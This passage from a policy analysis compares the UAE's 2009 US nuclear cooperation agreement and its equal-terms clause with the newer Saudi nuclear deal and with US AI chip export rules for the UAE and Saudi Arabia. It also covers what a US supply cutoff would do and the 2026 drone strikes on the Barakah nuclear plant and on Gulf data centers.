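U.S. officials wanted American companies to have an even larger role. David Sacks said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service. If Epoch AI is right about the first 200 megawatts, the American companies have secured use of the chips there but do not own them. Epoch AI is cautious about this and says Oracle may hold some of the purchasing rights.

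The reported split of the chips, one-fifth for G42 and four-fifths for American companies, could overstate Emirati control. G42's share of 500,000 chips a year would be 100,000, about as many as the first two buildings can hold. If G42 leased all of these to OpenAI, it would own a fifth of the year's chips but have none for its own models. At Barakah, by contrast, ENEC owns most of the plant and the electricity goes to the national grid.

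The July rule lets G42 and the American companies buy as many chips as they can afford and Nvidia will sell them. It does not preserve the four-to-one split, so the division now depends mainly on their contracts. The UAE has most control over chips that a government agency buys for itself, or that G42 owns and does not lease out. Neither government has published the number of these chips.

### Who the customers are

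OpenAI is the campus's main tenant. The governments want the site to serve users well beyond the UAE. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says that American cloud companies will be able to offer fast service from the campus to nearly half of the world's population.

Emirati organizations are likely to be important customers too. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced AI models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had signed agreements involving the Abu Dhabi government, state investment funds and energy companies. Funds in the region were also discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 to $30 billion, so some of OpenAI's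 Emirati customers could become its shareholders.

Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to run its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others for local businesses, public bodies and consumers. It estimated in 2025 that 59.4 percent of the population used generative AI, the highest share of any country it measured, and said it had difficulty keeping up with demand.

Who owns the chips makes little difference to most of these users. A hospital in Abu Dhabi that wants a model to summarize patient records needs a reliable service, and Microsoft can provide one. Ownership matters more to a ministry that wants to train a model on secret data, or to use AI for something an American company would refuse to support. Since July 2026, such a ministry has been able to buy its own chips without a license.

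## Equal terms: when Saudi Arabia is offered more

A state that gives up a technology before its neighbors do risks seeing one of them later get the same supply without giving it up. The UAE took that risk in 2009, and one paragraph of its agreement with the United States addresses it. That paragraph mattered little until July 2026, when the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could eventually allow the Saudis to enrich uranium.

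### What the clause promises

The equal-terms clause is at the end of the Agreed Minute, which is attached to the 2009 agreement and explains how to apply its articles. In the clause, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms will be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in a U.S. nuclear cooperation agreement with any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

If a neighbor gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details of those terms, which Washington must provide as far as American law and its agreements with the neighbor permit. The UAE can also ask for consultations on "the possibility of amending" its own agreement to restore equality.

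The clause gives the UAE a right to information and a discussion, but not an automatic right to the better terms. The UAE's own ban on enrichment stays in force during the consultations, and afterwards if they fail. The clause sets no deadline, and any amendment would probably have to go through Congress as a new agreement does. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, writes that the agreement "permits revision" if a neighbor gets more. This is true but makes the clause sound stronger than it is, since two governments can always revise an agreement if both want to.

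Emirati lawyers could argue that the clause requires more than consultations. Its first sentence promises without qualification that the UAE's terms "shall be" no worse, so they could say that the consultations are a way to keep that promise and that refusing to amend the agreement would break it. American lawyers would reply that the drafters foresaw unequal terms and provided only for talks. The American reading fits the text better, because the drafters would probably not have written "possibility" if they had meant to make an amendment compulsory.

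Clinton and Chu told Obama in their April 2009 memorandum that the negotiators had modeled the clause on the 1981 US–Egypt agreement. The negotiators also took from that agreement a provision that lets the United States have plutonium and other sensitive material removed from the country in exceptional circumstances. Egypt and the UAE both accepted an unusual American right and received an assurance that their neighbors would not be treated better.

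### The 2015 warning

The UAE's commitment came under strain in 2015, when the United States and five other powers accepted limited enrichment in Iran. That October, the Associated Press reported a conversation between Ambassador Al Otaiba and Ed Royce, by then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Royce, the ambassador said that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich, that Iran had won acceptance of its enrichment program, and that America's friends would now want the same.

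Royce had predicted this complaint at the 2009 hearing. He was describing a private conversation, and the ambassador's remark was useful to him because he opposed the Iran accord. The UAE's embassy told the news agency that the government had not formally changed its view of the agreement, a partial denial that left open whether the ambassador had made the remark.

Because the Iran accord was not a 123 agreement, the UAE had no claim under the equal-terms clause, and it did not publicly ask for an amendment. It continued building Barakah, relied on foreign fuel contracts, and never started an enrichment program. The episode suggests that Emirati officials saw the ban as part of a political understanding about the region, though their government still treated it as legally binding.

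### What Saudi Arabia has been offered

Saudi Arabia once had the same policy as the UAE, at least on paper. In a 2008 memorandum with the United States, published by the U.S. Department of Energy, it affirmed its intent to rely on international fuel markets "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The UAE stated the same intention in nearly the same words and made it binding a year later. Saudi Arabia instead spent more than a decade in talks with successive U.S. administrations, refusing both a ban on enrichment and the Additional Protocol.

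Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the resulting 123 agreement on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed two days later. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study is to begin as soon as the agreement takes effect. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". The two governments would also consult about transferring American enrichment plants or technology to the kingdom.

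Menton notes that the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply sensitive technology. But American negotiators do not usually write out the circumstances in which they might say yes, and the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

An enrichment plant using American technology could enrich uranium up to 5 percent, and the governments could raise that limit to 20 percent after a second study. The Iran accord had allowed only 3.67 percent. By the standard formula for separative work, enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of that work.

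The agreement replaces the Additional Protocol with a bilateral safeguards agreement, which IAEA inspectors would carry out. They could visit "covered sites", where the two countries work together, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building's use and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any joint activity starts. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has called it "added layers of very stringent verification".

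These inspections may well be strict, but they would cover too few places. If inspectors suspected a secret plant elsewhere in the kingdom, the Additional Protocol would let them ask for access to it. Under the bilateral agreement, Saudi Arabia would apparently have to consult but would not have to open the site. The agreement would also not cover uranium mining and milling that the kingdom did alone.

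The agreement came with two confidential side letters, one of which reportedly favors American suppliers. The letters may also explain the "black box", a reported plan for an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and operate without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia can pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

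The table compares the terms.

| Subject | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment plant at home | Forbidden, whoever supplies it | No permanent ban; reportedly free to proceed after ten years |
| Enriching American uranium | Only abroad, with American consent | Possibly at home, with American consent after the study |
| American enrichment technology | Transfer forbidden | Governments to consult after the study |
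| Inspections beyond standard safeguards | Additional Protocol, required before exports | Bilateral agreement for covered sites |
| Reactor and fuel suppliers | No preference for American companies | Partnership with "qualified suppliers" |

### Trump's statements

President Trump's description of the agreement does not match its text. He posted on his social media site that "There will be no enrichment of material!", but the agreement sets out a "potential future pathway" to enrichment in the kingdom. *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports his position as a new condition that Saudi Arabia permanently give up domestic enrichment. If Trump secured that condition in a binding text, the kingdom would be accepting the central term of the gold standard, but his post does not amend the agreement or bind the next president.

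Wright has been more careful since the signing. In November 2025, he said on Fox News that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association pointed out that he may have meant a joint declaration the two governments had just issued. After the signing, he said there was no reason "in the near term" to bring enrichment to a country that doesn't yet have a reactor.

On 23 July, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump said it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE, Bahrain and other countries recognized Israel. The agreement's text contains no such requirement. *Trump submits civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress for review* (Lee, Kim and Madhani, 2026) reports that the statement surprised the Saudis. Before joining, they want a clear path to Palestinian statehood, which Israel's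 prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejects.

The administration nonetheless sent Congress the agreement as signed. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that White House officials still insist on the condition and that Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it. Trump may be able to enforce it without amending the agreement. The UAE's agreement entered into force only when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes, and if the Saudi agreement works the same way, he could withhold the American note.

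### Ninety days in Congress

The administration submitted the agreement on 24 August 2026, which started Congress's review period of 90 days of continuous session. The count includes weekends and ordinary holidays but excludes days when either chamber is adjourned for more than three days under a resolution passed by both.

Without interruptions, the 90-day review would have ended on 22 November. But The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* reported in October that senators expected to vote by 13 December, and AGSI wrote on 3 December that the agreement should take effect later that month. If the review ended on 13 December, 111 days after submission, about three weeks did not count, presumably because of a recess.

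If this Congress adjourns *sine die*, meaning without a date to return, before the 90 days are complete, the count "starts anew" when Congress reconvenes (Nikitin, 2008, *U.S.-Russian Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the review ends in mid-December, it will finish with about three weeks to spare. If it is still incomplete when Congress adjourns, it will begin again under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

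Opponents in Congress have tried to block the Saudi agreement. House Democrats announced a resolution of disapproval on 17 September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced one in October, and on 1 December they said they expected a vote late that week or early the next. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, judged the measure unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it, and an override would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

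A new Congress could still obstruct the agreement after it took effect. It could hold hearings, restrict spending or pass a law attaching conditions to exports, though Trump could veto such a law too. The Arms Control Association cites the nuclear agreement with China as a precedent, because Congress made export licenses depend on certification that China was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions.

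### Whether a possible right is enough

The United States could argue that the Saudi agreement does not trigger the equal-terms clause. Saudi Arabia has been promised a study, and after the study it would still need written American consent to enrich American uranium. The United States could refuse every request for 30 years. On this argument, it has given Saudi Arabia nothing that it denied the UAE until it approves a request.

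The clause compares "terms and conditions", so Saudi Arabia's terms could be better than the UAE's even if it has built nothing. Article 7 bars the UAE from having an enrichment plant, whoever supplies it, and the public Saudi text contains no such permanent ban. If the reports about the side letters are right, Saudi Arabia may have agreed to wait ten years, while the UAE's ban has no ten-year limit.

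The study is also an improvement on the UAE's terms. The equal-terms clause covers "fields of cooperation", and American experts would spend two years working with Saudi officials on enrichment options. They could not easily do the same with the UAE, because Article 7 bars enrichment-related activities in its territory. The United States also required the UAE to bring the Additional Protocol into force before it would license exports, but has dropped that requirement for Saudi Arabia.

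Washington would have a better defense in the Saudi agreement's commercial terms. Saudi Arabia has agreed to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, while the UAE was free to give its main contract to South Korea and buy half its enriched uranium from Russia. If the equal-terms clause requires comparing the agreements as wholes, American officials could say that the Saudis accepted less freedom to choose suppliers in exchange for flexibility on enrichment. But the clause does not specify whether to compare the agreements as wholes or term by term. The Saudi concession may also be small, because the list of qualified suppliers can include foreign companies if both governments agree.

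The UAE has the stronger case, at least once the Saudi agreement is in force. Until then, the United States has only signed the better terms. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes the trigger as the United States concluding a more favorable agreement with another government in the region, and does not mention that government having to use its new terms first. Waiting for a centrifuge plant would make the clause nearly useless, because the UAE would not know it had a claim until many years after its neighbor gained the advantage.

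Even if the UAE proved its case, it would gain little. It would get consultations about whether it might have what Saudi Arabia has obtained, which is a study followed by consultations. American officials could also withhold the side letters, which probably contain the most important details, because the American duty to disclose is subject to American law and to agreements with the other state.

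### How Abu Dhabi has responded

The UAE government does not appear to have announced a request under the clause. Hacohen and Nachtigal (2026), in *טראמפ בצרות* ("Trump in trouble"), published on an Israeli news site on 26 July, write that Abu Dhabi is invoking the clause and asking for the same terms as Saudi Arabia, but their headline refers only to a threat. Without an official statement from either government, the report is weak evidence.

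It is still plausible. If the UAE wanted to use the clause, it would probably begin with a private request, as it did when it complained in 2015. It would also have reason to ask early, while Congress was still reviewing the Saudi deal and a complaint could embarrass the administration.

The UAE's public silence is just as easy to explain. It depends on US goodwill for weapons and chips, and it has spent more than fifteen years advertising its nuclear restraint. A national enrichment plant would probably lose money, so demanding one would raise questions about its purpose. The UAE might prefer to ask for something more useful in return for not pressing the grievance.

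The war with Iran has made the choice harder. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues that Iran has attacked virtually every country in the region this year, and that many of their leaders will conclude they need their own nuclear deterrent. The UAE has shown no sign of wanting one. But if its leaders saw enrichment as insurance, they would value it more after a drone strike on Barakah than they did in 2009.

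### The case against the deal

Critics say Washington is rewarding Saudi Arabia for refusing to compromise. The UAE accepted the ban and the Additional Protocol, but Washington has now offered Saudi Arabia more, even though its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb "as soon as possible" if Iran did. The critics expect the next buyer to notice that Saudi Arabia held out and got better terms.

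Critics also worry about how the agreement could affect the spread of enrichment to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises the question of what will happen with the next country to which the United States wants to export. Iran is the more urgent case. Republican Senator John Barrasso warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Tehran to give up enrichment, since American negotiators would be asking Iran to do without a technology that the United States might supply to Iran's rival.

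Washington would also depart from rules it had promoted. *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (Nephew, 2026) distinguishes the legal minimum in section 123 from the stricter policies that the United States has followed since discoveries about the Iranian and Libyan programs in 2003 and 2004. The United States pressed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member states coordinate their nuclear exports, to restrict sales of enrichment technology. Since 2011, the group's guidelines have called for buyers of that technology to have an Additional Protocol.

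The guidelines are not binding, and they allow suppliers to accept other appropriate safeguards arranged with the IAEA while a buyer's protocol is pending. American officials could try to argue that the Saudi safeguards agreement qualifies, but it would not fit the wording well, because Saudi Arabia has refused the protocol and there is no sign that one is pending. Secretary of State Marco Rubio once shared the critics' view. As a senator, he wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both the protocol and the ban.

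The precedent may be less dramatic than the critics suggest, because most of Washington's nuclear partners never accepted the ban. Menton counts 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. Omitting the Additional Protocol is more unusual. Among current partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack one, and they have a regional inspection system.

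### The case for American involvement

Supporters of the agreement point to what Saudi Arabia would do without it. Saudi Arabia is a party to the NPT and can legally enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards. It has already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors, at Duwaiheen, near the borders with Qatar and the UAE. Saudi Arabia had refused the gold standard for more than a decade and was unlikely to accept it just because Congress asked again.

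The supporters therefore see some American control as better than none. The Heritage Foundation's *Navigating the Rough Terrain of a U.S.–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* argues that overly restrictive terms would achieve neither commercial cooperation nor nonproliferation. With an agreement, American engineers would work inside the Saudi program, and American officials would have a say over the material it used. If enrichment went ahead in a black box, the kingdom would host the centrifuges without learning how to make them.

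There are commercial and strategic reasons too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said the agreement could deny Russia and China "a strategically important role" in the Saudi program, according to ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*. He added that it could increase the danger of proliferation without adequate limits, including limits on enrichment.

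This case is persuasive for reactors, because Saudi Arabia can buy them elsewhere and Russia and China have historically asked for fewer assurances than the United States. It is much less persuasive for enrichment technology, which neither Russia nor China has supplied to the kingdom. Menton finds little sign that either wants to transfer it to customers. Rosatom makes money by selling fuel for the life of a reactor, so it would lose business if a customer built its own enrichment plant.

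A purely Saudi program is a more serious possibility, but it would be slow. The kingdom has an unfueled research reactor and no power reactor, and a joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency publication has called some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. An American-built plant could let the kingdom enrich uranium years earlier than it could alone. Running the plant as a black box would reduce what Saudi engineers learned, but the kingdom could seize it if relations broke down, and details could leak during the joint study or through the Saudi nuclear regulator's work.

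The reported ten-year provision also weakens the supporters' argument. If Saudi Arabia can go ahead without the United States after a negative study, American involvement only delays a purely Saudi program. Supporters can fairly reply that ten years is a long time in the Middle East, and that without the agreement there would be no delay.

Washington could have offered an ordinary 123 agreement instead of the gold standard or the terms it signed. Such an agreement would have required Saudi Arabia to get American consent before enriching American uranium, without a permanent ban or a detailed path to consent, and could have included the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia might have rejected that too. But if the aim was to sell reactors and keep some influence, the administration has yet to show publicly why it needed to offer more.

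The UAE has four working reactors and Saudi Arabia has none, which is evidence against the charge that the deal punishes restraint. Saudi Arabia's better terms come 17 years after the UAE's and concern an option it may never use. The UAE's restraint may not explain its whole lead, because Saudi Arabia delayed for other reasons too. Still, an Emirati official comparing the two countries' electricity supplies would not conclude that Abu Dhabi had made the worse choice. The comparison would look different if, in 2040, Saudi Arabia had both reactors and an enrichment plant while the UAE was still banned from enrichment.

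### Chips without an equal-terms clause

The published text of the AI partnership contains no equal-terms promise. The two governments may have included one in their unreleased "joint commitments," but neither has mentioned one. The July 2026 rule also contains no promise about how Washington will treat the UAE's neighbors.

The UAE's main regional rival for chips is Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. When Humain launched in May 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain planned to build up to 500 megawatts of data centers with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with an order of 18,000 GB300s. Stargate UAE's planned capacity is twice those 500 megawatts.

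In November 2025, Washington approved the same quantity of chips for G42 and Humain on the same day. G42 had by then broken with Huawei and accepted American security rules. These measures did not win it approval for more chips than Humain, though they may have earned it better treatment in other ways.

The UAE gained an advantage over Saudi Arabia in July 2026, when a rule exempted G42 and the other approved entities from the license requirement. The rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia. Humain still needs a license under the general controls, so Washington can set a quantity and attach conditions each time.

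| Chip access | G42 | Humain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 authorization | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Under the July 2026 rule | No license needed | License still needed |
| Limit on quantity | None in the rule | Set by the license |
| End date in the rule | 6 April 2027, unless Washington extends it | Not applicable |

G42's advantage could disappear quickly. If Washington let G42's approval lapse in April 2027 and gave Humain the same freedom a month later, the UAE would have no published right to be told the terms or to ask for equal ones. In a similar nuclear case, the 2009 agreement would at least give it a right to consultations.

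An equal-terms clause for chips would be harder to apply than the nuclear one. A ban on enrichment means the same in 2026 as it did in 2009, but a promise of 35,000 chips loses value whenever Nvidia releases a faster model. Applying the clause would require comparing total computing power, the list of approved buyers and the conditions on use. The clause could cover these reasonably well by requiring the United States to offer the UAE any license exemption it gave another country in the region. Saudi Arabia would have more reason to ask for such a clause than the UAE, which has the better terms today.

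## How supply can stop: termination, expiry and attack

Losing supply is a worse risk for the UAE than unequal terms. Its exposure depends on how easily the supplier can withdraw access and how easily the UAE can take back what it gave up. The nuclear agreement limits the grounds on which Washington can end cooperation, but it probably holds the UAE to its ban on enrichment and reprocessing for as long as the Barakah plant runs. Under the chip deal, Washington can withdraw access almost at will, and the UAE can reverse most of its concessions almost as quickly. The war with Iran has since shown that an enemy can also interrupt both kinds of supply.

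### Grounds for ending nuclear cooperation

Under Article 13 of the agreement, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, either government may stop cooperating at once, demand its goods back, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice if the other materially violates Articles 5 to 10, or ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The United States may also do this if the UAE explodes a nuclear device.

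It would be hard to use a trivial breach, such as a late inventory report, as a pretext for ending cooperation, though a hidden centrifuge hall would be a strong reason to do so. The injured government has to consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it was an accident that the other side can fix, must try to allow a reasonable time to fix it. In a dispute about safeguards, the United States must also consider whether the IAEA's board has acted against the UAE.

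The right to demand goods back covers whatever one side supplied under the agreement and any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with it. The government that takes the goods must pay their fair market value after removing them. American companies supplied the four coolant pumps in each reactor at Barakah. If Washington took back one reactor's pumps, the UAE would lose about 10 TWh of electricity a year until it found replacements. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth $500 million a year, but the payment would cover only the market value of the used pumps.

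The United States can also have nuclear material removed even if the UAE has not breached the agreement. In exceptional circumstances of proliferation concern, it can require plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to be sent to the United States or to a third country that both governments accept. This applies to unused American fuel as well as spent rods. The United States must pay market value for material it takes itself. The drafters presumably had something like a war or a coup in mind, but the clause lets Washington decide what qualifies.

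The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also stop supply more slowly, without any formal step, by leaving applications for export licenses undecided. The UAE would have little recourse.

### A ban that outlasts the agreement

The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, unless the governments extend it. Under Article 17, the Article 7 ban on enrichment and reprocessing can remain in force after the agreement expires or either government terminates it. The ban then ends only when no material, equipment or component covered by the agreement remains in the UAE or under its control anywhere, or when both governments agree that what remains is no longer usable.

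To wait out the ban, the UAE would therefore have to get rid of everything it had received under the agreement. The agreement covers a shipment only if the recipient's government has confirmed that it does, so an American wrench shipped without that confirmation would not matter. The reactors' American pumps are almost certainly covered. The fourth reactor entered service in 2024, so if it runs for 60 years, its pumps could keep the ban in force until 2084.

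The UAE could replace the pumps with Korean ones, but to end its obligations under Article 7 it would also have to give up any American fuel. One spent assembly from Framatome's factory in Washington state, left in a pool at Barakah, would keep the article in force. Sending the assembly to France for storage might not change that if the UAE still controlled what happened to it.

The American promise to help with fuel supply is in Article 4, which does not survive the end of the agreement. If the governments let the agreement lapse in 2039, the UAE would still have to do without enrichment, but the United States would no longer have to try to keep it supplied with fuel. The equal-terms clause would survive with the rest of the Agreed Minute, but it would do little to make up for the loss of that promise.

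Neither article lets a government withdraw just because it regrets the exchange. General treaty law allows a state to suspend or end a treaty that the other side has seriously broken, so the UAE might argue that a deliberate American fuel embargo had released it from Article 7. It would have to show that American officials had not even tried to do what was feasible. If it won the argument, it could legally build an enrichment plant, but it would have no centrifuge industry, and its reactors would need fuel long before the plant was ready.

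Article 13 also remains in force after 2039, so the United States could still demand its goods back if the UAE enriched uranium. That threat would weaken as the UAE replaced American parts and fuel with those from other countries.

### An export rule can change in a day

The UAE has no comparable protection for its chips. The published framework of May 2025 sets no duration, grounds for termination or notice period. The July 2026 rule is binding, but the Commerce Department can amend it as easily as it made it. According to the Federal Register, export control law exempts such rules from the usual requirements to propose a change, invite public comment and delay the effective date. The rule became public at 11:15 am on 10 July and took effect the same day. The same law also exempts export controls from most of the court review that applies to other federal rules.

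To cut off G42, the department would only have to delete the company from a table. It could also do nothing, since G42's approval lapses in April 2027 without a further notice.

The department can move even faster by writing to the seller. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the limits on China. Three months later, the government said it would grant the licenses. The same legal powers apply to chip sales to the UAE, although the UAE is in better standing with the US than China is.

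Washington has less power over chips that have already arrived. The rule gives it no right to take them back, so G42's servers are safer from recall than Barakah's pumps. A sudden cutoff is also less likely because it would hurt Nvidia and the American companies on the campus, but this gives the UAE no legal claim.

The UAE's own concessions on AI are nearly as easy to reverse, because it has made no published promise to keep them. A sale of most of G42 to American investors would be harder to reverse, because the UAE would have to buy back the shares or seize them.

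### Bills in Congress

Congress could tighten the terms by law. The bill that House members introduced on the day the campus was unveiled would require location verification for advanced chips, making it easier to notice if any left Abu Dhabi. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, is meant to let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips over the internet as well as their export. Critics of the July rule complain about the lack of control over such renting. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced under the new Democratic majorities.

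Neither bill would make the UAE's access more secure. To do that, Congress would have to write the UAE's favored status into law, which the Commerce Department could not amend. Congress did something similar for Australia and Britain in December 2023, when it told the State Department to exempt them from many arms-export licenses once their own controls were comparable. Such a law would give the UAE a more durable return for its concessions than the July rule, but it would need votes from members who worry about China's ties with the Gulf.

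### If all American supply stopped on one day

Suppose Washington stops all American exports, services and staff for the UAE on a single day. It does not demand anything back or press other countries to join in. Barakah is running normally, and G42 owns and operates 35,000 GB300 chips, the number Washington authorized in November 2025.

| Time since the cutoff | Barakah | G42's data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
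| One day | All four reactors run as before | The chips run, but American cloud services and closed models are gone |
| One year | Two or three refuelings with Korean-made fuel | Up to 9 percent of the chips have failed |
| Three years | Eight refuelings; spare parts are the main worry | Up to a quarter have failed, and the rest are far behind new chips |

Each reactor at Barakah runs for about eighteen months between refuelings, so a cutoff would have no immediate effect. When refueling is due, South Korea can still make the assemblies, and Russian, French and British companies can still enrich the uranium. The UAE would lose one of its converters and the Framatome factory, which was still at the testing stage in 2025. Worn parts would become a bigger problem by the third year, although South Korean companies now make coolant pumps and control systems for reactors in South Korea.

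The outcome would be much worse if South Korea joined the embargo. Washington could press it to do so through the same controls that covered the original sale. With both the Korean and American factories closed to it, the UAE would have no fabricator. If ENEC had one reload in store for each reactor and refuelings were evenly spaced, each reactor could finish its current run and complete one more. The first would stop after a little under two years and the last after three. The UAE would have that long to get a new fabricator's fuel designed, tested and approved.

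A cutoff would disrupt the data center most on the first day. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so G42's would keep working. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so their customers in the UAE would lose those models immediately. G42 agreed in 2024 to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud, so it might also lose access to its own systems. It could switch to models that anyone can download, including the UAE's Falcon and K2 Think V2 and several from China. A hospital that used an American model to summarize records might need a few weeks to test and install a substitute.

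After that, the chips would slowly wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips failing in a year. Some faulty chips need only a reset or a repair, so this is a high estimate of permanent losses. At that rate, G42 would have about 31,900 working chips after one year and 26,400 after three.

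Obsolescence would reduce the value of G42's chips more than breakdowns would. A GB300 does about eight times as much training arithmetic as the A100, which Nvidia launched five years earlier. If chips kept improving at that pace, a new chip in the third year would do about three and a half times as much as a GB300. G42's surviving chips would then do a little over a fifth of the work of 35,000 new ones. By contrast, a kilowatt-hour from Barakah keeps its value when a neighboring country builds a newer reactor.

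The biggest difference from Barakah is that G42 could not fully replace its supplier. The UAE would be less vulnerable if Chinese chipmakers caught up, though it would then have to buy from the suppliers it had turned away to satisfy the US government.

### The strike on Barakah

On 17 May 2026, three drones entered the UAE from the west. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that the UAE intercepted two of them. The other hit an electrical generator outside the Barakah nuclear plant's inner perimeter and started a fire, and the plant's third reactor lost its outside power supply.

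A reactor needs electricity even after operators shut it down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and pumps have to carry the heat away. At full power, a Barakah reactor produces about 4,000 megawatts of heat. By a standard approximation, it would still be producing about 240 megawatts just after a shutdown, 40 an hour later and 18 after a day. If cooling failed for long enough, the fuel would melt, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

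Operators shut the reactor down (Arab News, *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack*, 2026), and emergency diesel generators took over. The reactor relied on them for about 24 hours (Arms Control Association, *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns*). Outside power returned the next day (UN News, *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal.

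Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's grid cut off outside power to the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant in November 2022. The Arms Control Association overlooks this when it calls the Barakah attack the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing outside power because of a military attack. But the Barakah drone hit equipment at the plant itself. The reactor there had also been running, whereas the six reactors at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant have been in cold shutdown since late 2022, according to Euronews (2026). Fuel is much hotter in a reactor that has just stopped, so Barakah's operators would have had less time if the diesel generators had failed.

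The UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq for the attack on its nuclear plant, according to *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*, an AFP news agency report carried by SpaceWar. The attack followed weeks of Iranian drone and missile strikes during the war.

The international response was quick. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, briefed an emergency meeting of the Security Council and warned of the "most serious" consequences of a direct hit, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*. He visited Barakah on 2 June. Three days later, the agency's board held an extraordinary meeting at the request of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Calls for Strengthened International Protection of Peaceful Nuclear Facilities* (2026). In October, six IAEA experts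 invited by the UAE spent eight days examining how the plant and the authorities had responded.

The experts praised how quickly operators had restored power, the regulator's oversight and the improvements since the attack. They recommended more resilient infrastructure and better coordination between nuclear safety and security. The agency could help the UAE learn from the strike, but it cannot prevent another drone attack.

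The UAE briefly lost a quarter of its nuclear capacity in the attack, or about 6 percent of its electricity, although its fuel supply and its agreement with Washington were unaffected. Neither foreign fuel contracts nor a national enrichment plant could protect against such a loss, and the plant would have been another target.

### Attacks on American data centers

Iran had struck American data centers in the Gulf eleven weeks earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) dates the first attacks to the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Reuters reports damage to two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

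AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Six months later, it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Customers with no second copy had lost their files permanently, whereas KEPCO might be able to replace a lost fuel assembly.

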